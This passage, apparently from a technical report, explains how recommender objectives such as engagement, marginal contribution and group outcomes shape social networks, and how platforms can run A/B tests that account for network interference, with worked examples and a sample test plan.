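where γ is how much the user values being different, X is the number of other people who use the source, and Δ is how much more alike two ideas from that source are than two ideas from unaided people. If Δ is 0.05, ten other users impose 39% of the maximum cost, and 50 impose 92%. If Δ is 0, the source adds no extra redundancy however many people use it.

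Azad and Baten compared people's ideas with those of three language models on three tasks: short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for objects. On every task, each model's outputs were more alike than people's. Asking a model to answer as people with different personalities could reduce the similarity. The study did not measure what people write after using a model, so the harm to real users remains a prediction.

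## Choosing what the recommender should maximise

Baten and colleagues trained SocialMuse to maximise each person's marginal contribution. Most social platforms' recommenders maximise engagement. A recommender could also maximise each person's own performance, whatever other people are doing, or a measured outcome for the whole group, such as how many members cooperate.

| Objective | Data it needs | Network effect it can miss | How it can fail |
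|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Clicks, follows and time spent | Effects on people's work and on anyone who doesn't click | It rewards whatever keeps people active, including dissatisfaction |
| Own performance | A score for each person's results | Several people producing the same thing | It sends everyone to the same source |
| Marginal contribution | Each person's results and what others have already supplied | Contributions that are valuable only in combination | One person takes an option that another person needed |
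| Group outcome | Results for many whole groups, or a realistic simulation | Who gains and who loses within the group | It improves the wrong outcome, or can't tell which suggestions helped |

Platforms already log engagement, but for the other objectives someone must decide what counts as a good result and then measure it. Group outcomes also provide fewer examples to learn from. Each round of the SocialMuse test produced 360 individual scores but only 20 group scores.

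A person's own performance is a good objective when duplication does no harm, as with the doctors who all learn about the same dangerous drug combination. Marginal contribution also works there if the group's total is measured in safer patients rather than distinct facts. The hundredth doctor to learn about the danger then adds as much as the first, so the recommender would not send that doctor elsewhere just because others already know.

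### When engagement rewards bad matches

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) compares engagement to a group outcome in a simulated network. Agents played a game with each of their contacts. Two cooperators earned 1 point each and two defectors earned nothing, but a defector who met a cooperator gained 2 points while the cooperator lost 1. Agents tended to copy contacts who did better. They could also replace a contact who defected, and a recommender chose the replacement.

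Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximise the number of replacements, used as a proxy for engagement, and others to maximise the final number of cooperators. The two goals conflict because an agent surrounded by cooperators has no reason to replace anyone. In networks of 500 agents, simple rules that recommended cooperators generally produced more cooperation and fewer replacements, and rules that recommended defectors did the opposite.

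Recommenders that maximised engagement usually left few cooperators. The exception was a network of 30 agents, where the best engagement maximiser ended with about half of the agents cooperating, a high share compared with the results of the simple rules. Maximising engagement can therefore lead to a good outcome, but the objective itself does not make one likely.

Real users can also leave a recommender that serves them badly. In another version with 1,000 agents, Carvalho let agents copy their contacts' choice between a recommender that suggested cooperators and one that suggested random agents. The first started with 10% of the agents and ended with about 56%. In the end, 47% of all agents cooperated, compared with 6% when everyone used the random recommender. Carvalho used random suggestions because he lacked the computing power to train an engagement maximiser for a network of this size.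 A trained one might have been harder to displace.

### When choosing for one person at a time is good enough

SocialMuse tries to find each person's largest marginal contribution in turn. Under certain conditions, a recommender that always succeeds in this achieves at least half of the best possible total. Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved this in 1978, and *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization* (Goundan and Schulz, 2007) restates and extends the result.

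Let f(S) be the group's total when its members have made the set of choices S. The theorem has three conditions:

- **Nothing comes from nothing:** f(∅) = 0.
- **The total never falls:** f(A) ≤ f(B) whenever B contains every choice in A.
- **Returns diminish:** f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B) whenever B contains every choice in A and e is a choice outside B.

Mathematicians call the last condition submodularity. It means that a choice adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains the small one. The number of distinct ideas meets all three conditions if each choice leads to a fixed list of ideas. Adding a list never removes ideas from the pool, and the more ideas the pool already has, the more likely the list is to repeat them.

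Each person has their own set of options. The recommender takes people in any order and gives each person the option that adds the most to the total so far.

To see why this reaches at least half of the optimum, let G be the total it achieves and O the best possible total. Keep everyone's choices and add the choices they would have made in the best arrangement. The new total is at least O, because additions never reduce it. But each added choice contributes no more now than it would have done on that person's turn, since returns diminish. On that turn, it would have contributed no more than the option the recommender picked. All the additions together therefore contribute at most G, so

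O ≤ G + G = 2G

A very small group can reach this bound. Person 1 can supply idea a or idea b, and person 2 can supply only a.

| Person 1 | Person 2 | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1 |
| b | a | 2 |

When the recommender advises person 1, nobody has supplied an idea yet, so a and b would each add one. If it picks a, person 2 has nothing new to offer, and the group ends with one idea instead of two.

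A better tie-breaking rule would not solve the general problem. If a is worth 1.01 and b is worth 1, the recommender has to pick a, and the total is 1.01 instead of 2.01. Advising person 2 first would solve it, but a platform can't choose when its users arrive. It could instead reserve some options for people who have few alternatives.

The bound describes the worst case, and results are often better. In the earlier example with six seekers and two sources, choosing for one seeker at a time produced as many distinct ideas as any division of the seekers could.

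Real recommenders also make mistakes. Goundan and Schulz show that if each suggestion contributes at least 1/α as much as the best one available, the total is at least 1/(1 + α) of the optimum. If every suggestion is at least half as good as the best one, α is 2 and the guarantee falls from a half to a third. Nobody has measured how close SocialMuse's suggestions come to the best available pair, so its value of α is unknown.

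### When people choose for themselves

Users can ignore suggestions and do what suits them. In 2002, Vetta proved a related result for self-interested choices. It concerns Nash equilibria, which are situations where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024), which applies the theorem to a game about the diversity of generated output, lists its conditions:

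- The group's total has diminishing returns.
- Each person's reward is at least their marginal contribution, given what everyone else is doing.
- The rewards add up to no more than the group's total.

If the total also never falls, every Nash equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimum. *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups* (Liu, Chong and Pezeshki, 2016) sharpens this bound to 1/(1 + c), where c is the curvature. The curvature is 0 when contributions never overlap and 1 when overlap can make one of them worthless. If every contribution keeps at least half of its value whatever other people do, c is at most 0.5 and the guarantee rises to two-thirds.

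*Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) shows that rewarding people with exactly their marginal contribution meets the conditions on rewards. Other rules also meet them, and the choice of rule can affect how many ideas the group has. If the first person to supply an idea in the two-person example gets all the credit, as in SocialMuse's score, person 1 earns one point from either idea. Person 1 then has no reason to switch from a to b, so the group can stay at one idea. If everyone who supplies an idea shares the credit equally, person 1 earns half a point from a and a full point from b, so person 1 switches and the group has two ideas.

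According to *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021), the best reward rule for problems of this kind, in which people try to cover as many different items as possible, guarantees 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum. Encouraging people to care about the group is less reliable. It would solve the two-person example, because person 1 would switch to b to raise the total, but *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that the worst case across all such games remains half the optimum even when people partly value the group's total.

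### Why inspiration can break the guarantee

Ideas often become valuable in combination, which violates diminishing returns. Suppose two people can each supply either an ordinary idea worth 1 or their half of an invention. The halves are worthless alone but worth 10 together. A recommender that advises one person at a time picks the ordinary idea twice, for a total of 2. Neither person would want to switch alone, since half an invention adds nothing to an ordinary idea.

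If the invention were worth 1,000, the total would still be 2, so no fixed fraction of the optimum is guaranteed. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) confirms that without diminishing returns, equilibria can fall below any fixed fraction of the optimum even when people receive their full marginal contribution. The game in Colas and colleagues' simulation, where players combine elements to discover new ones, also lacks diminishing returns, which may be one reason to search for sharing programs that serve the whole group.

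The total can also fall, because an extra idea takes time to read, and a wrong answer in a murder mystery can mislead people who would otherwise have found the right one. The theorem also assumes that each person's options are fixed, but inspiration changes what people can supply later. A source that adds little today may teach someone a technique that leads to many new ideas next month.

SocialMuse's short task probably comes closer to meeting the conditions than most creative work, because it counted separate ideas and gave no credit for combining them. Even there, the guarantee would cover only the total and would not limit how concentrated followers become or how unequally the members benefit.

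### Recommending links between groups

Some recommenders are designed to correct a problem in the network. In *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2025) modelled a professional network with a privileged group and an unprivileged one. Each person needs one opportunity, such as a job referral, and receives a random number of them from outside the network. People pass any spare opportunities to randomly chosen contacts. Every link takes effort from both people, such as time spent finding each other, unless the recommender suggests the link.

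Suppose each person receives either two opportunities or none, and the chance of receiving two is 60% for privileged people and 10% for unprivileged people. A contact helps only when one person has none and the other has a spare. A link between two privileged people therefore raises each person's chance of having an opportunity by 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points.

| Link between | Gain for each person, in percentage points |
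|---|---|
| Two privileged people | 24 and 24 |
| A privileged and an unprivileged person | 4 and 54 |
| Two unprivileged people | 9 and 9 |

The mixed link has the largest combined gain, but the privileged person will refuse it if each person gives up the equivalent of 12 points to form a link. The only links will then be between privileged people. The groups separate because privileged people have more to offer and can find contacts who offer as much in return, even though nobody in the model prefers their own group.

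Now suppose the groups are the same size and the platform recommends one mixed link to each person. These links are free, so both sides accept them, and no further link is worth its cost.

| | Privileged | Unprivileged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| Links without recommendations | 72 | 10 | 41 |
| One recommended mixed link each | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The scores are percentage chances of getting an opportunity, minus any link costs. In this example, recommending nobody makes the groups more unequal, while mixed links make them equal and raise the average. The average rises because fewer spare opportunities go to people who already have one.

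Dwork and colleagues proved that mixed links reduce inequality and increase average welfare in large populations if the groups start out unequal enough and link costs are within a suitable range. Adding more links does not always help, because when people have many contacts, several may each pass an opportunity to the same person, who can use only one. In some of the plotted cases, average welfare began to fall once the platform recommended more than a certain number of links.

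The proofs compare recommending mixed links with making no recommendations, and with making a larger share of recommendations within each group. They don't cover a friend-of-friend algorithm like Twitter's. They also assume that every opportunity is equally useful to everyone. A nurse has little use for an engineer's spare job referral, so a platform would have to match people by occupation as well as by group.

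Links between groups may also spread attitudes. Frei, Everall and Ringsmuth (2023), in *Guided rewiring of social networks reduces polarization and accelerates collective action*, simulated agents who disagreed about conserving a shared resource. Linking agents with opposite views made the population reach agreement faster than in a fixed network, while linking agents with similar views slowed agreement. How far apart the new contacts were in the network made little difference.

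But in these simulations the wider environment slightly favoured conservation, so contact between the two sides converted more opponents than supporters. If the environment had favoured the opponents, the same links might have spread their view faster. When agents were very stubborn, the initial majority against conservation often persisted.

### Recommending for a user's social circle

Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, changed content recommendations instead of links. In their simulation, users and creators have opinions on several topics. Users' opinions move towards those of their contacts and the creators they watch, and creators' opinions move towards those of their audience.

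A recommender that maximises satisfaction suggests the creators whose opinions are closest to the user's. This produces separate clusters of users around particular creators. The socially aware version works as follows:

1. It finds everyone who can influence the user through a chain of at most d links.
2. It averages their opinions with the user's own.
3. It suggests the five creators closest to that average.

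For example, if a user's opinion on a topic is 0.8 and the three people who influence that user have opinions of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2, the recommender looks for creators near 0.3. With d = 0, it uses only the user's own opinion and looks for creators near 0.8.

In a network of 600 users and 50 creators, setting d = 3 greatly reduced clustering while satisfaction remained high. With d = 6, satisfaction was much lower. Schüepp and colleagues also ran the recommender on a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, again with simulated opinions.

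This model defines satisfaction as how closely content matches the user's opinion, so broadening the suggestions always counts as a loss. Some real users enjoy content they disagree with, which would make the true loss smaller. Others might stop using the platform, a possibility the model leaves out.

Fewer clusters may also mean more homogenisation. When d is large, the averages for different users cover many of the same people, so they become similar. The recommender may then suggest the same few creators to almost everyone, which would concentrate attention on them. The measures of clustering and satisfaction would not show this, so a platform that tried the method should also track the Gini coefficient for creators.

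### Training a recommender on the group's result

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a recommender directly on a group outcome and tested it with people. Groups of 16 played a 15-round game for real money. In each round, a player could cooperate, which cost $0.05 per contact and gave each contact $0.10, or defect, which cost nothing. The recommender, called a "social planner" in the paper, then suggested links to add or remove, and players could refuse.

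The planner learned by trial and error in games with simulated players, because learning from real groups would have taken far too long. McKee and colleagues then compared it with three alternatives, using 768 participants in 48 groups. Across all groups, about 70% of players cooperated at the start.

| Suggestions | Cooperation in the final round |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8% |
| Random changes | 57.0% |
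| Separate defectors from cooperators | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 77.7% |

The random suggestions provide a comparison that the SocialMuse test lacked. Changing links at random seems to have slowed the decline in cooperation, but the planner did far better.

The recommender almost always suggested links between cooperators and advised defectors to drop links with one another. Early in the game, it also suggested many links between defectors and cooperators, which left defectors with a few contacts, nearly all of them cooperators. In Carvalho's simulation, separating the two types by recommending cooperators only to cooperators and defectors only to defectors led to less cooperation than random recommendations did.

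A recommender that maximised each player's next payoff would not have suggested these mixed links to cooperators. A cooperator gains $0.05 per round from a link with another cooperator but loses $0.05 from a link with a defector. A mixed link benefits the group only if it helps change the defector's behaviour, and one player's payoff in the next round does not include that effect.

The planner also concentrated links, with cooperators making up 96.7% of the well-connected centre of the network, but earnings were more equal than in the other conditions. A platform that judged the planner only by the Gini coefficient for links might have rejected it.

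The planner had some advantages that a social platform lacks. It had access to every player's latest decision, and cooperation was easy to count and clearly profitable for the group. Training in simulation works only if the simulated players respond as real people do. On a platform with millions of users, errors in the simulation could be harmful and hard to notice.

Similar methods can control resources instead of links. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner to divide a shared fund among people who could return some of the money with interest or keep it. The planner was trained to maximise the players' total return, but it also produced roughly equal gains, partly by temporarily giving less to people who kept the money. Equality helped sustain the fund in this game, but a group's total return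 can also rise while some members lose.

A trained planner's behaviour can be difficult to explain. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) converts a planner's learned policy into readable rules based on local resources and each agent's number of links. The study used only simulated agents, but readable rules would make it easier for users or regulators to object to a policy before a platform adopts it.

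### Who pays for a better network

A suggestion that helps the group may be less useful to the person who receives it. A platform can control this trade-off with a combined score:

score = (1 − λ) × own performance + λ × marginal contribution

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the group. For the second of the two designers in the earlier example, source A scores 5 × (1 − λ), since its five ideas are no longer new. Source B scores 4 whatever the weight, because its four ideas count fully under both objectives. The recommender therefore switches to B when λ exceeds 0.2.

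The platform could also limit how much worse each user's suggestions become, for instance by shortlisting those that are nearly as good for that user as the best one, then choosing the one with the largest marginal contribution. Lowering the scores of popular accounts, as Twitter may have done, needs less data, but it treats a popular account with unique ideas the same as one that everybody has already copied.

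Someone still has to decide what these methods should include in the group's total. Dwork and colleagues count opportunities used, Schüepp and colleagues try to break up clusters of opinion, and McKee and colleagues count cooperation. Each goal is reasonable in its setting, but people may disagree when the goals conflict. For example, a platform may see a close-knit cluster as a problem while the people in it see a valuable community. Carvalho notes that people often have incompatible goals and argues that any measure of what is good for them needs regular feedback and revision.

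Letting users opt out would respect their preferences, but it could undo the benefit to unprivileged members. In the professional network example, privileged members score 64 with the recommended links and 72 on a platform that makes no recommendations. They have the most reason to opt out, and unprivileged members gain only if the privileged members stay.

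## Testing the effect on the whole network

Before a platform adopts any of these objectives, it needs to know what would happen if every user had the new recommender. Platforms usually run an A/B test, which gives a random group of users the new version and compares them with users who keep the old one. On a network, this comparison can be wrong even if the assignment is random.

Suppose a platform has 100 views to distribute between two equal groups of creators, and each group normally gets 50. If the platform boosts one group in its ranking, that group gets 60 views and the other gets 40, so the boost seems to increase views by 50%. But the boosted group's extra views all came from the comparison group. If the platform boosts both groups, neither has an advantage and each gets 50 views again. A larger experiment would measure the gap between the groups more precisely, but the gap would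 still be misleading.

Interference is the effect of one participant's treatment on another participant's outcome. The platform wants to know

effect of a full launch = average outcome if everyone has the new version − average outcome if nobody has it

but during an A/B test some people have it and others don't, so neither average is observable.

Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, report an experiment on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. The experiment applied a new algorithm for promoted videos to a random half of creators, whose videos received 56% of the exposures. The researchers also ran the new and old algorithms in two separate networks, where treated and untreated videos could not compete. The ordinary comparison between the two groups of creators showed a significant gain in one measure of engagement,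 which could have led the platform to launch the new algorithm, but the separate networks showed a significant loss in the same measure.

### Where interference comes from

On Weixin Channels, interference came mainly from competition for attention. Treated videos took exposures from untreated ones and reached different kinds of viewers, so dividing engagement by exposures would not fully correct the comparison. Competition can also carry over from one session to the next. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) reports that earlier rankings affected later ones, causing substantial interference even with a method that placed untreated advertisements almost where the old ranking would have put them.

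Treating some users can also affect the untreated users they are linked to. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017) gives the example of a LinkedIn member who gets a better feed, likes and shares more posts, and so changes what their connections see.

This type of interference can make a test understate the effect. Suppose having a new feed raises a user's activity by 6%, and having contacts with the feed raises it by up to another 4%, in proportion to the share of contacts who have it. If a random half of users get the feed, about half of each user's contacts will have it. Activity then rises by 8% among treated users and 2% among untreated users. The measured difference is 6 percentage points, but a full launch would raise activity by 10%.

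Concentration is especially hard to test by treating only some users, because all users share one network, whose follower counts have a single Gini coefficient. Engineers can compare the new follows made by treated and untreated users, but accounts that treated users make popular may then be suggested more often to untreated users.

### When two recommenders learn from each other

Interference can occur even between users who have no contact, if the two recommenders being compared train on the same data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

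A large test that promoted recently published content in some countries but not others showed signs that the effect spread between countries. Users in the untreated countries also engaged more with recent content, especially where their past viewing overlapped with that of treated countries. The shared system had probably learned from treated users' responses which new content was appealing. This evidence is only correlational because the researchers did not randomise how much countries' viewing overlapped.

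Shared data can even make the worse recommender score higher in a test. Suppose song A pleases 50% of listeners and song B would please 60%, but B's first few listeners happen to dislike it. A cautious recommender always plays the song with the better record, so it never tries B again. An exploring recommender chooses at random for 10% of its plays, finds that B is better, and then plays B 95% of the time. If the two share data, the cautious recommender also switches to B and plays it every time, so it scores slightly higher than the recommender whose exploration it relied on.

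| Training data | Listeners pleased by the cautious recommender | Listeners pleased by the exploring recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Each recommender's own | 50% | 59.5% |
| Shared | 60% | 59.5% |

When two recommenders share data, the cautious one learns from the other's experiments without taking the same risks. If the platform then chose the cautious one for everyone, those experiments would stop, and a good song with an unlucky start could stop being recommended.

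Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that this reversal occurs for several standard algorithms. Shared data can make the worse algorithm look better if it explores too little, but the test still identifies the better algorithm if the worse one explores too much. Recommenders that rely heavily on existing popularity explore little, so ordinary tests may favour recommenders that concentrate attention.

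Platforms often release a new version to more users in stages. Li and colleagues also propose treating a fall in the average outcome across all users as a warning sign. If the average falls as the version that seems better reaches more users, that version may have depended on data from the other one. A seasonal change could also lower the average, so a fall is a reason to investigate rather than proof.

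Training each recommender only on its own users' data prevents the two versions from learning from each other's data, but it leaves each with less to learn from. This would especially disadvantage a new version tested on 5% of users. The platform can reduce the problem by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) instead keeps the shared data but weights each record by how likely it is to have come from each version.

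### Which design to use

No design removes every source of interference:

| Design | What it estimates | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise clusters | The effect when most of a user's contacts have the same version | Less precision | Effects that cross between clusters |
| Separate whole networks | The effect of a full launch in a smaller network | Fewer people and items to recommend | Effects that depend on the network's size |
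| Stagger the launch | The effect of getting the new version earlier | A slower launch | Long-term effects after everyone has it |
| Switch the recommender on and off | Whether the effect reverses | More groups and a longer test | Interference, if the test randomises individuals |

A platform can group users who often interact with each other into clusters and give everyone in a cluster the same version. In the feed example, if 90% of each user's contacts were in the same cluster, the measured effect would be 9.6 percentage points, close to the true 10. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at Facebook that can randomise clusters and individuals side by side. A clear difference between the two estimates is evidence of interference. Clusters go out of date as people form new links. Chance differences also matter more, because there are far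 fewer clusters than users.

*Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019) builds each cluster from one member and that member's immediate connections. This shows how changing the connections' treatment affects the central member, but it leaves out effects that spread further.

Good clusters can be hard to find. In *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, Su and Yan (2026) measured leakage at LinkedIn. Leakage is the share of an account's interactions that involve people in the opposite group. Discarding accounts with high leakage removed 85% of the sample but reduced overall leakage only from 30.0% to 28.7%. Removing the accounts with the highest leakage in stages instead, and reassigning their contacts each time, cut leakage to below 10%.

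But this method first excludes accounts with extremely large networks, typically the top 0.1%, which are the most important ones to include in a study of concentration. Su and Yan reweight the remaining accounts to represent the whole platform, but reweighting cannot show what happens to the largest accounts if none are in the sample.

Platforms can also split both creators and viewers into separate networks, each with its own recommender and content. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) uses this design at Kwai, a short-video platform, because creators whose videos reach both treated and untreated users can't be used to measure the effect of either version of the recommender. The SocialMuse experiment also compared separate networks, though its networks shared six sources.

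Separation can change users' behaviour even when the recommender stays the same. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two groups of viewers identical recommenders, but one group had access to 10% of creators and the other to 70%. The 10% group spent 12.3% less time on new and little-known content and completed 19.0% fewer of these stories. Losses across the whole feed were about ten times smaller.

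Shen and colleagues estimate the loss as

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where p is the share of creators in the network and α depends on the measure of engagement. For viewing time, α is 14.9, so keeping the loss to 5% requires 47% of creators in each network. For completed stories, α is 9.2 and each network would need 62%, which is impossible with two separate networks. The formula also underestimated the losses in a very small network with 2% of creators and viewers.

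If both networks are equally small, much of this loss cancels out when the platform compares them. But the platform is still testing a recommender with fewer good options than it would have after a full launch.

Random separation is even more damaging for friend suggestions. If a platform divides its users into two equal networks at random, only half of the existing links have both ends in the same network. A friend-of-friend path survives only if all three people are in the same network, so only a quarter of these paths remain. With ten networks, only 1% remain. The test would be more realistic if each network were a community that already had few links to the others, such as a separate university.

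A platform could stagger the launch of a recommender, introducing it in ten randomly chosen countries in January and ten others in July. Until July, the second group shows what would have happened in the first without the recommender, apart from effects that cross borders. Twitter launched its recommender too quickly in 2010 to leave such a comparison group.

Some companies instead alternate the whole platform between two versions, so that only one runs at a time, but Brennan and colleagues warn that effects can carry over from one period to the next. Follows made under one version remain after the switch, so alternating daily would be a poor way to test recommendations of people to follow.

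The X experiment illustrated that switching a recommender off may not undo the effects of switching it on. A full test needs four groups: people who never have it, people who gain it, people who lose it and people who keep it. Randomising communities rather than individuals would also capture more of the recommender's effects on users' contacts.

### Changing newcomers' networks on Twitter

Even a large randomised experiment may be too narrow for a platform's needs. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) tested whether new Twitter users were more likely to stay if they followed people from different social circles, known as structural diversity. Earlier studies had found that people with more diverse networks were more active, but those people might also have differed in other ways that explained their activity.

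The study covered 4.2 million people who joined in 2016. About 500,000 had enough suitable suggestions for the researchers to make their networks more or less diverse. The researchers randomly assigned these users to receive either the normal suggestions or suggestions of 20 accounts drawn from one, two or three groups of similar accounts.

They treated two accounts as similar if many of the same people followed both:

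similarity = followers in common / √(followers of one account × followers of the other)

For example, if two accounts have 100 and 400 followers and share 20 of them, their similarity is 20/200 = 0.10. A lower average similarity among the accounts a user follows means a more diverse network.

The suggestions clearly changed the networks of people who followed exactly the 20 accounts offered. Average similarity was 0.084 in the least diverse group and 0.051 in the most diverse. But the groups were about equally likely to visit Twitter between 90 and 120 days after joining. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the least and most diverse groups ran from −4% to +7% of the average retention rate. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of tweets or likes either.

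Among users outside the experiment, those with more diverse networks were more likely to stay, as in earlier studies. This relationship was much weaker among people who were eligible for the experiment and received the normal suggestions. The original correlation therefore probably reflected differences between the people who form diverse networks and those who don't.

Only about 2% of eligible users, roughly 2,500 in each group, followed exactly the 20 suggested accounts. They chose to do so after seeing the suggestions, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are comparable. But a large bias is unlikely, because similar shares accepted in every group, and the mix of countries, languages and devices among those who accepted was nearly identical across groups.

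The experiment measured the effect on individual newcomers while the rest of Twitter stayed largely the same. If every newcomer had a more diverse network, posts might spread differently and different accounts might become popular. *Recommendation systems on social networks* (Su, 2018) presents this experiment alongside the 2010 launch study, which covered the whole follow network.

### Weak ties and jobs on LinkedIn

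*A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) used randomised changes to LinkedIn's "People You May Know" recommender to study how new connections affect job changes. Sociologists have long argued that weak ties, such as those with distant acquaintances, are especially useful to job seekers because they provide information that close friends don't have.

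The study analysed experiments from 2015 and 2019 involving more than 20 million people. Some versions of the recommender led members to form more weak ties, and others led them to form more strong ones. Members created about 2 billion connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

The researchers measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One was how often the two people exchanged messages. The other was the overlap between their contacts:

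strength = M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

where M is the number of mutual connections, and D₁ and D₂ are the two people's total numbers of connections. This is the Jaccard index for their contacts, leaving out the two people themselves.

The researchers counted a job move as made through a tie when one person joined a company where the other already worked, and the two had been connected for at least a year before the move. Meeting these conditions does not prove that the contact helped in any particular case, so they compared members who had received different versions of the recommender.

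As a simplified example, if one version leads to 1,000 extra weak ties and two extra job moves, the estimated effect is two moves per 1,000 ties. This estimate uses only the differences caused by random assignment, which separates the effect of connections from the effects of ambition or sociability.

The results depended on how the researchers measured the strength of a tie. A new tie became more likely to lead to a job move as the number of mutual connections rose to about ten, and less likely beyond that. When they measured strength by messages instead, the weakest ties were the most likely to lead to a job move. Without the randomised comparison, stronger ties had seemed more useful on both measures. Weak ties led to more job applications in industries that relied heavily on digital technology, while strong ties did so in some less digital industries.

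Rajkumar and colleagues checked for several kinds of interference. The different versions did not noticeably change how much members posted or how many connection requests they received. If one member's new connection removed a suggestion from another member's list, LinkedIn had enough members to replace it.

These checks do not cover competition for jobs. Suppose 20 equally qualified people apply for ten vacancies. If they were split at random into two groups of ten, each group would normally get five jobs. If better suggestions help the first group hear about vacancies sooner, it might get seven jobs and leave three for the second. The first group then has more than twice as many jobs as the second, but employers have still filled only ten vacancies. If everyone received the suggestions, each group would get five again.

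The labour market as a whole could still benefit if employers filled vacancies faster, found more suitable people or created more jobs. To find out, LinkedIn could give the new suggestions to 80% of job seekers in some cities, 20% in others and nobody in the rest. If job seekers without the suggestions did worse in cities where more people received them, the suggestions would have helped some people partly by harming others. LinkedIn could then compare total hires, pay and how long people stayed in their new jobs across the cities to see whether the market gained overall.

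### A test plan

Suppose a platform for designers wants to switch its people recommender from maximising engagement to maximising marginal contribution. The numbers below are illustrative, and the platform should set its own before the test begins.

The experiment randomises whole communities. The platform finds 60 communities in which at least 90% of follows and views stay inside the community, and keeps their largest accounts in the sample. It pairs communities of similar size and concentration, then randomly gives one of each pair the new recommender. Each version of the recommender trains only on data from its own 30 communities. In ten other communities, the platform randomises individual designers to see how much the results of an ordinary A/B test would differ.

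The main outcome is the number of distinct ideas in a random sample of 1,000 new designs from each community. People who don't know which recommender a community used also rate the designs' quality. The platform tracks how unequally new follows are distributed, using the Gini coefficient and the share that goes to the top 1% of accounts, though the "Goldilocks" experiment showed that a lower Gini is not a success by itself. It also tracks the total number of designs, the overlap between the accounts that designers follow, and how many designers leave.

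All communities use the old recommender for the first month, which shows how much they normally vary. The 30 treated communities then use the new one for six months. After that, 15 of them return to the old recommender for another six months, while the other 15 keep the new one. Job changes take longer to appear, so a study of them would need to run longer.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of communities, not the number of designers. If the change in the Gini coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.03 across communities, the standard error for the difference between two groups of 30 communities is 0.03 × √(2/30), or about 0.008. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.015 on either side of the estimate. Pairing similar communities may narrow the interval.

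**Stopping.** The platform examines the results after two, four and six months, because checking every day would produce more false alarms. It stops the rollout if any of these occurs:

- The number of distinct ideas or the average quality rating falls by at least 5%, and the confidence interval excludes zero.
- The Gini coefficient for new follows rises by more than 0.03 with no clear increase in distinct ideas.
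- Designers with below-average follower counts lose more than 10% of their new follows, compared with similar designers in the other communities.
- The test of individual designers shows a gain, but the comparison between communities rules out a gain large enough to justify the launch.

If the new recommender passes these checks, the platform expands it in stages and pauses if average results fall as more communities get it. Any harm that persists in the 15 communities that switched back is a reason to set stricter limits on the expansion, because the platform could not quickly undo the same harm elsewhere.
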